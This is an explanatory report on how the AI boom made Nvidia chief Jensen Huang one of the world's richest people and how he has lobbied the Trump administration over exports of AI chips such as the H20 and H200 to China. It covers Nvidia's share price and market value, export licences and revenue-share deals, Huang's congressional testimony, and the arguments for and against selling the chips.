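# Jensen Huang's fortune from the AI boom and Nvidia's influence on US chip export policy

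## How did Nvidia make Jensen Huang one of the world's richest people?

Jensen Huang, born in Taipei in 1963, is an electrical engineer who co-founded the American chip company Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since, apart from eleven days in November 2026. Nvidia's chips train and run most advanced AI systems. Demand for them after the release of ChatGPT turned Nvidia from a maker of gaming hardware into the most valuable company in the world by June 2024. Huang became one of the world's richest people because he and his family had kept about 3.5% of the shares.

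The boom also gave him political influence. Huang has used his access to President Donald Trump to argue that Nvidia should be free to sell AI chips to China. Some legislators and former officials want to keep China from getting those chips. Huang has also publicly dismissed warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe or eliminate jobs on a large scale. Nearly all of his wealth is Nvidia stock, so he has a very large personal stake in how governments settle these questions.

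### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. An ordinary processor has a modest number of cores that each work quickly through instructions in order, while a GPU has thousands of simpler units that do the same kind of calculation on different numbers simultaneously. Video games needed this first, because the colour of one pixel seldom depends on the colour of the next, so many pixels can be calculated together.

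AI training has the same structure. An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs a piece of text through the model, measures how far its prediction of the next word was from the actual word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Almost all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the chip can compute each cell of the result without waiting for the others.

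By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion fragments of text would therefore need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. A GPU that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,800 years, while 50,000 of them would finish in four weeks if the work divided evenly. Companies then need more GPUs to run the finished model for users.

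Only a few factories can make such chips, and the special memory they need is also scarce, but buyers have still paid heavily for them. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that five large technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025. That total was expected to rise by 75% in 2026, to roughly $700 billion, though it also covers networking, cooling and everything else a data centre needs.

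Other firms also design AI chips, but Nvidia keeps its customers partly because of its software. In the early to mid-2000s, the company spent more than a billion dollars on CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Researchers built AI tools on CUDA, and later researchers built on those tools, so a developer who wants to switch to a rival's chip now has to adapt and retest the code. CUDA had one million developers in 2018 and five million by 2024. By 2025 Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for GPUs that train and run AI models.

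The US government decides where Nvidia may sell its best chips. Under export controls, a company needs a licence to send certain technology to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, including how strictly officials review each class of chip. It can approve a licence application, refuse it or attach conditions. In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. A month later, Nvidia unveiled the A800, a chip for Chinese customers that stayed within the new limits.

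### From a diner to $239 a share

Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem planned Nvidia at a Denny's diner in San Jose, California, and put in $200 each. They wanted to make graphics chips for PC games. Venture capital firms, including Sequoia Capital and Sutter Hill Ventures, later added $20 million, and the company nearly lost it all. Its first chip built images out of four-sided shapes, while Microsoft's graphics software supported only triangles. In 1996 Huang cut the staff from 100 to 40, and a $5 million investment from the games company Sega kept the business going. When the RIVA 128, a chip designed for triangles, went on sale in August 1997, Nvidia had enough cash for one more month's wages. The company sold about a million in four months. Nvidia listed on the stock market in January 1999 and later that year released the GeForce 256, the first product it marketed as a GPU.

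For more than a decade Nvidia remained mainly a games company. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. AlexNet beat all rivals by a wide margin in that year's main image-recognition contest. Nvidia had already heard of Stanford researchers using its GPUs for purposes other than graphics. According to ABC News, the company redirected its investments towards AI after AlexNet.

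The big money came ten years later, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had built ChatGPT with Nvidia chips, and other technology companies rushed to buy the same hardware. Nvidia's share price rose by more than 1,300% between the launch and its all-time high of $239.24 in October 2026. The table compares Nvidia's market value (share price times number of shares) with its revenue for the fiscal year, which ends in January. The first market value and the last two are estimates from the share price.

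| Moment | Revenue, fiscal year | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | $27 billion (to January 2023) | about $0.4 trillion |
| World's most valuable company, June 2024 | $61 billion (to January 2024) | $3.3 trillion |
| First company to close above $4 trillion, July 2025 | $131 billion (to January 2025) | $4 trillion |
| Share-price peak, October 2026 | $216 billion (to January 2026) | just under $6 trillion |
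| 2 December 2026 | $216 billion (to January 2026) | about $3.7 trillion |

Nvidia's profit grew faster than its market value over these years. Annual profit rose from $4.4 billion to $120.1 billion, about 27-fold, while revenue rose eightfold and market value rose about fourteenfold at its peak. In the fiscal year to January 2026, Nvidia kept about 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as net profit, an unusually high margin for a company that sells physical goods. Investors have to judge whether customers will keep buying at this rate and at these prices, and their judgment changes abruptly. In January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong model with less computing power, Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day, a record at the time for any US company.

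### What the fortune consists of

Huang's wealth rose with Nvidia's share price, from about $3 billion in 2019 to $90 billion in May 2024. Executives of listed US companies must publicly report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. *Jensen Huang holds $52.5 million less in Nvidia stock* (Gerut, 2026) uses Huang's filing of 2 December 2026, which lists 811,175,412 shares. He holds about 70 million of them directly and the rest through three trusts and six limited liability companies. At that day's closing price of $151.72, his holdings were worth about $123.1 billion, down from about $172.2 billion on 18 September, when the share price was $212.17.

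Almost all of that $49 billion drop came from a fall in Nvidia's share price rather than from selling. Huang's direct holding shrank by 345,748 shares between the two filings, neither of which gives a reason, but those shares were worth $52.5 million, about a thousandth of the decline. With 811 million shares, his stake gains or loses about $0.8 billion for each dollar the price moves. At the October peak of $239.24, the same stake would have been worth about $194 billion, some $71 billion more than on 2 December.

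Other counts of Huang's shares are higher. *Nvidia-Gründer Jensen Huang* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, gives Huang and his wife Lori 870 million shares across trusts and other entities, worth more than $136 billion. The gap is probably due to the couple's charity, the Jen-Hsun & Lori Huang Foundation. *Lori Huang's Nvidia-funded foundation gained about $2.3 billion in a day* (Borrelli, 2026) puts its holding at roughly 59 million Nvidia shares, which would bring the 811 million count to 870 million. A strict count of personal wealth would exclude the foundation's shares, since it must use its assets for charitable purposes. However, *Jensen Huang’s net worth drops $10 billion as Nvidia stock slides* (Burleigh, 2026) attributes all 870 million to Huang himself and family trusts.

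Forbes appears to use a figure close to the larger count. It valued Huang at about $144 billion at the close of 23 November, Borrelli noted, when the shares stood at $165.05. That valuation matches about 872 million shares, or the 811 million in his filing plus about $10 billion of other wealth. Much of the remaining difference between published figures arises because they were calculated on different dates, and his fortune can change by tens of billions of dollars in a week.

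Huang's rank among the world's richest people has risen just as quickly. Forbes's annual list for 2026 ranked him eighth, with $154 billion, according to Scripps News' *Forbes 2026 World's Billionaires List is here* (2026). Forbes Italia's *Jensen Huang di Nvidia ha guadagnato 15 miliardi di dollari* (2026) reported that in late August, after a one-day gain of $15 billion, he passed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle to take sixth place. By early September, Forbes's running estimate of his fortune was $199 billion, according to Pequeno's *Il patrimonio netto di Jensen Huang sfiora i 200 miliardi di dollari* (2026).

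November undid most of that. On the 5th, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, investors sold AI shares because they expected the new majority to restrain data-centre construction. Nvidia's shares fell 9.3%. Huang lost $15.1 billion, which left him with $150.9 billion, and dropped from ninth to 13th on Bloomberg's index, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang drops from world’s top 10 richest after Nvidia chips sell-off* (2026). Forbes cut its estimate by $44 billion over the month and ranked him 14th in December with $133 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Jensen Huang's Fortune Falls $44B* (2026). Both the share price and the Forbes estimate fell by about a quarter in November, as one would expect when Huang's fortune consists almost entirely of Nvidia shares.

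### Eleven days out of office

Huang's position at Nvidia accounted for part of November's swings. He resigned as president, chief executive and director on 12 November, after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the Justice Department is investigating over possible export-control violations. According to Burleigh, the board had already opened an independent inquiry into reports that he had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort", but said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey C. Jones, a director, took the new post of board chair.

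The shares fell by 28% after his departure, according to Bilanz. Nvidia invests in many of the companies that buy its chips, and some investors feared that this support would weaken or collapse without Huang. He soon made it known that he would be "honored" to return if the company asked, but the board turned him down. Jones told analysts on the quarterly earnings call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, as Nolan recounted in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Meanwhile, an open letter started by an Nvidia employee gathered more than 206,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's.

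On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on his platform, Truth Social, that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang and that this would be best for both the company and the country, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Trump also spoke to Huang that day. On Monday morning, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to give Huang back all three of his positions.

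The president took credit for the board's decision, telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Associated Press). When asked whether he had called into the board's meeting, he said only that he "was represented" there. Borrelli reported that he did call the board as it deliberated.

The board's own account was more reserved. Jones said that Huang was the right person to lead Nvidia and that his return served stockholders, employees, partners and customers. The company added that, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", the board was confident that Huang posed no national security risk. According to Trump, Attorney General Todd Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. This did not clear Huang, since the Justice Department's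 investigation of Megaspeed and Nvidia's own inquiry were both still running.

Trump's intervention probably mattered a good deal. The board reversed itself within a week of its refusal and within a day of his public call, and it cited the government's assurance as one reason for its decision. But the directors also faced a revolt among staff and investors and a share price that had lost more than a quarter of its value. The analyst Dan Ives, whom Nolan quoted, thought the board had no choice. Nobody outside the boardroom can say whether those pressures would have been enough to change the decision without the president.

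Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher that Monday, at $165.57, and closed at $165.05. The rise added more than $30 billion to the value of Huang's stake in one day. It also helped lift the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, by 4.7%, its largest daily gain since April 2025.

Jones stayed on as chair and Kress went back to running the finances. The board has recently set up a National Security and Export Control Committee, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer. According to the Wall Street Journal, the SEC has opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

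## What did Huang seek on chip export rules, and what did he win?

Huang wanted Nvidia to be free to sell its AI chips almost everywhere, including China, and under President Trump he got a good part of that. The administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have capped sales to most of the world. It stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but reversed that decision three months later. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200. Trump demanded a share of the revenue from both chips, and he still has not let Nvidia sell China any Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

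### Chips designed to fit the limits

Under the controls of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on BIS's measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. Connection speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

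Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing the chip-to-chip connections of the A100 and H100 without reducing their processing power, so for about a year Chinese companies could legally buy nearly all the computing power of Nvidia's best chips.

In October 2023 the Biden administration dropped the connection test and required a licence for every data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more. The new rule also restricted some weaker chips that packed a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many of them. Nvidia gave the H20 a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which these restrictions began for a chip that dense.

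| Chip | Processing score | Connection (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.4 | restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.4 | free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | free until April 2025, then by licence |
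| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | by licence since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | not approved |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing score, but its memory is faster. When a trained model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new word fragment, so memory speed often limits how fast the chip can work. The H20 was therefore quite good for running models, though poor for training them.

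### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced the AI diffusion rule, which limited AI chip exports to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, still faced almost no limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced quotas.

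The quota for each middle-tier country was a combined processing score of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards it, and companies that met US security standards could apply for larger allowances. American cloud companies could also build data centres in these countries if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The Biden administration wanted to keep the largest AI data centres in the US and allied countries, and to stop China from getting chips through third countries.

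Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret and said it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. The company then tried to persuade the incoming Trump administration to change course, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Nvidia's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2025 listed the rule by number.

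BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The same day, Huang was with Trump in Riyadh, where Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Nvidia still needed a licence for such sales under older rules, but the country quotas were gone. Microsoft, Oracle and several middle-tier governments had also objected to the rule, so Huang cannot claim all the credit.

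### The H20 ban and the 15% deal

Huang's first attempt to protect the H20 failed. On 4 April 2025 he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. Early press reports said he had won a reprieve for the chip, but on 9 April officials told Nvidia it would need a licence to send the H20 to China. They cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. They also extended the requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, closing the gap that the processing score had left.

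On 14 April, Nvidia said it and its partners would produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. Trump celebrated the pledge, but officials told Nvidia that same day that the licence requirement would last indefinitely. The $500 billion was a forecast of the value of the goods, not a promise to spend that much on factories.

Nvidia first warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use. The charge it eventually booked was smaller, at $4.5 billion, because it found other uses for some of the materials. Nvidia could easily survive the ban. Its net profit for the nine months to 26 October 2025 was $77.1 billion, up from $50.8 billion a year earlier.

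Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences. The timing suggests that Huang's appeal helped, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had included the H20 in a trade deal to secure Chinese rare-earth magnets. Both may have contributed to the decision.

The licences did not arrive until August, after Huang had met Trump again. On 11 August, Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales to China and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. Nvidia's rival AMD agreed to the same share for a similar chip. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that the government should not gamble with national security to raise money.

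### Was the revenue share legal?

Lawyers raised two objections. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour tax on exporters for this reason. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge must roughly match their use of it, and 15% of revenue is unrelated to the cost of processing a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging any fee in connection with a licence application.

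The administration offered little legal defence. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. The 2018 law lets officials refuse a licence but does not permit them to charge for one. Supporters could argue that Nvidia agreed to pay, and that a government free to refuse a licence may also attach conditions to it, but the power to refuse does not obviously include the power to charge.

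Nobody has tested the deal's legality in court, largely because the companies with the clearest right to sue had accepted it. In late August, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

### The H200 deal and the 25% tariff

The administration went from allowing sales of the H20 to China to allowing sales of the H200 within four months. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed China's chip purchases but not Blackwell, according to ABC News. Huang met Trump in Washington on 3 December. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds.

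When two House committees interviewed him under oath on 1 December 2026, Huang described how he and Trump reached the 25% figure. Cameron (2026) quotes the transcript in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Trump first demanded 50%. Huang thought this was too high and suggested 15%, the rate Trump had already accepted for the H20. Trump then decided on 25%, and Huang accepted. Huang would have liked to pay less, but he called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us".

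This account comes only from Huang. The four lawmakers who questioned him complained that he could not recall important details, and the White House Counsel's Office had emailed his lawyers guidance before the interview. Still, he had little reason to invent the 50% figure, because it makes the president look willing to sell approval on a national security matter for whatever he could get.

The administration changed how it would collect the money. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president tax imports that threaten national security. H200s bound for China must travel from factories in Taiwan through the United States, where Nvidia pays the tariff on entry and an independent laboratory tests the chips before they leave. This makes the payment an import tax, which the Constitution allows,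 rather than a licence fee.

The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the H20 payment, but it is still open to challenge. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls largely on chips that are imported and then re-exported. A court could decide that it is in effect an export tax. It is also hard to see how importing chips bound for China threatens the US.

Under the BIS rule of January 2026, officials review licence applications case by case for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. They previously refused such applications by default. The H200 qualifies for this review, but the B200 exceeds both limits.

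An exporter also has to show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. For each chip, it may send China no more than half the total processing power it has sold in the United States, or one H200 for every two sold at home. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to keep out military users, and the application has to identify certain foreign customers who would use the chips over the internet. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s, Cameron reported, though fewer may have been delivered.

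### Lobbying, gifts and access

Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly eight times the $640,000 it spent in 2024, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2025 total was still well below Meta's $26.29 million, and it came to about 23 cents for every $10,000 of Nvidia's revenue.

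For the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million. Its filing names five lobbyists, four of whom had worked in Congress or the federal government. It lists three bills on chip exports:

- the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location
- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China
- the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet

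Lobbying filings do not show which side a company took. Nvidia spent another $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter, less than the AI developer Anthropic did (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). In August 2026 it also formed a political action committee, a fund for donations to election campaigns (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*).

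These totals leave out much of the effort. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a lobbying campaign of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. Its sources said Teter spoke to government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

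Nvidia's biggest success in Congress came in December 2025, against the GAIN AI Act. The act would have required chipmakers to offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia argued that it never kept American customers waiting to serve foreign ones, and that the act would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. The act also had wealthy supporters. Microsoft backed it publicly, and Anthropic also lobbied on it, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

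On 3 December, Huang met Trump and also visited Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee; NOTUS, a Washington news site, pictured him on his way to see them. He told reporters that the chip export bill would do the country more harm than the diffusion rule. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the measure out of the defence bill. But the BIS rule a month later included a milder requirement than the bill's to protect American supply.

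Huang himself dealt mainly with Trump and Lutnick. He told the House committees that before October 2026 he spoke to Trump a handful of times a year, usually by phone, and met Lutnick about as often (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). When Trump called, Huang generally went somewhere private to talk. He routinely deleted messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any with Trump or Lutnick. Outsiders may therefore never be able to check much of what he asked for.

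Nvidia also gave $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House, about five times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the money. He said he did not know who had made the request, but that it was not Trump and, as far as he knew, not Lutnick. His testimony does not establish that Nvidia got anything in return. But a company that depends on the administration for licences would find it hard to refuse such a request, and other companies that need licences will have noticed the gift.

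### Trump's Nvidia shares

Trump also has a financial interest in Nvidia. His accounts held at least $12 million of its stock at the end of 2025 and traded it more than three dozen times from January to September 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). The totals are imprecise because officials report their holdings in broad value ranges. EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026) cites a Washington Post estimate of $13 million to $62 million at the end of August 2026, up from $615,000 to $1.3 million at the end of 2024. Nvidia's share price rose by about 39% in 2025, which would have turned $1.3 million into only $1.8 million, so most of that year's increase must have come from additional shares.

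The filings do not show who chose the trades. The White House says that outside institutions manage the accounts with computer models that copy stock indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence them. This is plausible because Nvidia is one of the largest companies in any broad US index. *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (Mollman, 2026) reported purchases of up to $380,000 in September 2026 and noted that the disclosure does not establish that Trump directed any trade or used inside information.

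Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Mollman that such trades raise concerns that a president could trade on government secrets or pursue policies that increase the value of his own shares. Independent management addresses the first concern well but does little about the second, because Trump can see from his own disclosures that he owns Nvidia stock, and he decides whether Nvidia may sell to China.

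### What Huang did not get

Huang's main failure was not winning approval to sell Blackwell chips to China. Nvidia designed a reduced version for that market, the B30A, and in August 2025 Trump said he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. Senior advisers opposed this before Trump's October meeting with Xi. In November, Trump said only the United States should have the most advanced chips, and officials told federal agencies that they would not allow B30A sales to China. The H200 announcement a month later explicitly excluded Blackwell.

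Huang still wants those sales. He told the House committees in an interview that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% of Blackwell revenue too. Trump played down the Blackwell restrictions the same day, according to *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026), but he did not lift them.

Huang also did not free Nvidia's weaker chips from licensing. Before April 2025, the company could ship the H20 to China without a license, but it now needs approval for every H20 or H200 order. He no longer contests the principle of licensing, at least under oath. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he accepted that the US needs to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules for advanced chips.

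## Has the record borne out Huang's case for selling AI chips to China?

The record has only partly borne out Huang's case. He argued that if Nvidia could sell in China, Chinese developers would keep building on American technology. But after the US licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for China, Beijing restricted purchases, and most of the chips apparently never arrived. His warning that Nvidia's absence would help Huawei, its main Chinese rival, is better supported, although Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. His 2025 claim that there was no evidence of chip diversion has not held up.

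### Huang's argument

Huang made his fullest case in April 2026, in a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He first claimed that the US cannot stop China from building powerful AI. China has plenty of electricity, a large chip industry and, by his count, half of the world's AI researchers. Its factories are several generations behind those that make Nvidia's chips. But Huang said their chips roughly match Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200, and that developers trained most of today's models on Hopper. A Chinese company with weaker chips can also connect more of them, because it has the electricity to run them.

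If China will have advanced AI anyway, the US can still influence whose hardware it runs on. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and have mostly built them on Nvidia chips. If they tune future models for Huawei chips instead, customers in India, Africa and the Middle East will have a reason to buy from Huawei too. Programmers seldom leave a computing platform once they have built on it, so Huang thinks losing Chinese developers now could cost American companies sales around the world for a long time.

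He also points to the size of China's AI market, which he told investors in May 2025 was worth $50 billion. That August he suggested it might grow by half each year, which would bring it to about $75 billion in 2026 and more than $100 billion in 2027. Huang argues that without Nvidia, Huawei gets those sales and can spend the money on better chips. In prepared remarks to two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said, "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei became the largest maker of mobile network equipment, and the US no longer has a major company in that business.

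Huang does not propose selling China everything. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), he said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He told Patel that American and Chinese researchers should also agree on what not to use AI for.

### The case against

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a policy statement of 27 July 2026 that the US "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". He thinks such chips would speed up China's AI development. On this view, Chinese developers have the talent and the electricity but not enough computing power, so each chip the US sells them eases their worst shortage.

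Patel illustrated the security argument to Huang with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. In April 2026 Anthropic held the model back and gave selected companies time to fix the flaws. A Chinese developer that built such a model first might not have given American companies that time. Computing power also determines how many copies of a model can run at once, and a million copies hacking software would be more dangerous than a thousand.

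Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power and that China already had enough. Yet he also said that the US has 100 times as much as anywhere else. If that is even roughly right, Chinese developers must be short of computing power. Patel noticed another tension, between Huang's claims that China could manage without Nvidia and that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips are better. Both can be true, since companies will use a worse chip if they have no choice. But then access to the better chip would let them do more, which is what Amodei objects to.

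Patel also relayed Amodei's remark that selling the chips is like Boeing boasting that it made the casings for nuclear missiles sold to North Korea. Huang called this "lunacy". The analogy is loose, because most uses of AI chips are civilian and China can make some chips of its own. But Huang never directly answered Patel's narrower question of whether extra computing power for China has any downside, and talked instead about the downside of giving up the market.

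Both men have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whose open models are often cheaper, and needs the same scarce chips. It runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well, so it depends less on Nvidia than many AI companies do. Huang complained that the restrictions sacrificed the chip industry "all for the benefit of one company". *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, a commentary on the interview, cautions that Huang was promoting his own business.

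Members of both parties in Congress oppose the sales. At the Senate hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the US (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

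Some evidence supports the military concern. In 2022 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records, nearly all of which were designed by American companies, including Nvidia. But the small number suggests that export controls can do only so much, since it is hard to stop an army from getting chips when it needs only a few. Huang told the House committees that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

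### Is China short of computing power?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough of January 2025, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned Blackwell chips. The official's account suggests, but does not prove, that leading Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for training.

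Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. Other figures are much lower. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the 910C, in 2026. These are forecasts and plans, and Huawei may have exceeded them. Huang may also have been counting weaker chips.

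Even 600,000 910Cs a year would leave a large gap. The 910C can do about 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 12,800 on BIS's measure of processing power, compared with 15,832 for the H200. Together, the 580,000 H200s that the US licensed would have about 20% more processing power than a year of 910C production at the planned rate. They would therefore have relieved China's shortage considerably, which supports Amodei's main point.

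Huang's warning about Huawei has some support too. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Chinese companies have since moved some of their work to domestic chips. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) describes a June 2026 test in which a unit of the state-owned operator China Mobile ran AI on Huawei hardware in a live telephone network.

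Global Times is a state newspaper with good reason to praise Chinese chips, so its caution about training is notable. It quotes a researcher, Chen Jing, who said that Huawei and other domestic chips could already handle many of the tasks in running a finished model. Training is harder because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. Chen thought the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to 12 months, but that the companies would struggle to expand for the next generation of models. The export controls therefore seem to be slowing Chinese training, as their supporters predicted, and giving Huawei customers, as Huang predicted.

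### Licensed, but mostly not delivered

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing files that the government normally keeps secret. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that exporters had asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. The table uses the buyers listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and the "Others" row is the rest of the total.

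| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Others | about 308,000 | – |
| Total | about 580,000 | 300,000 |

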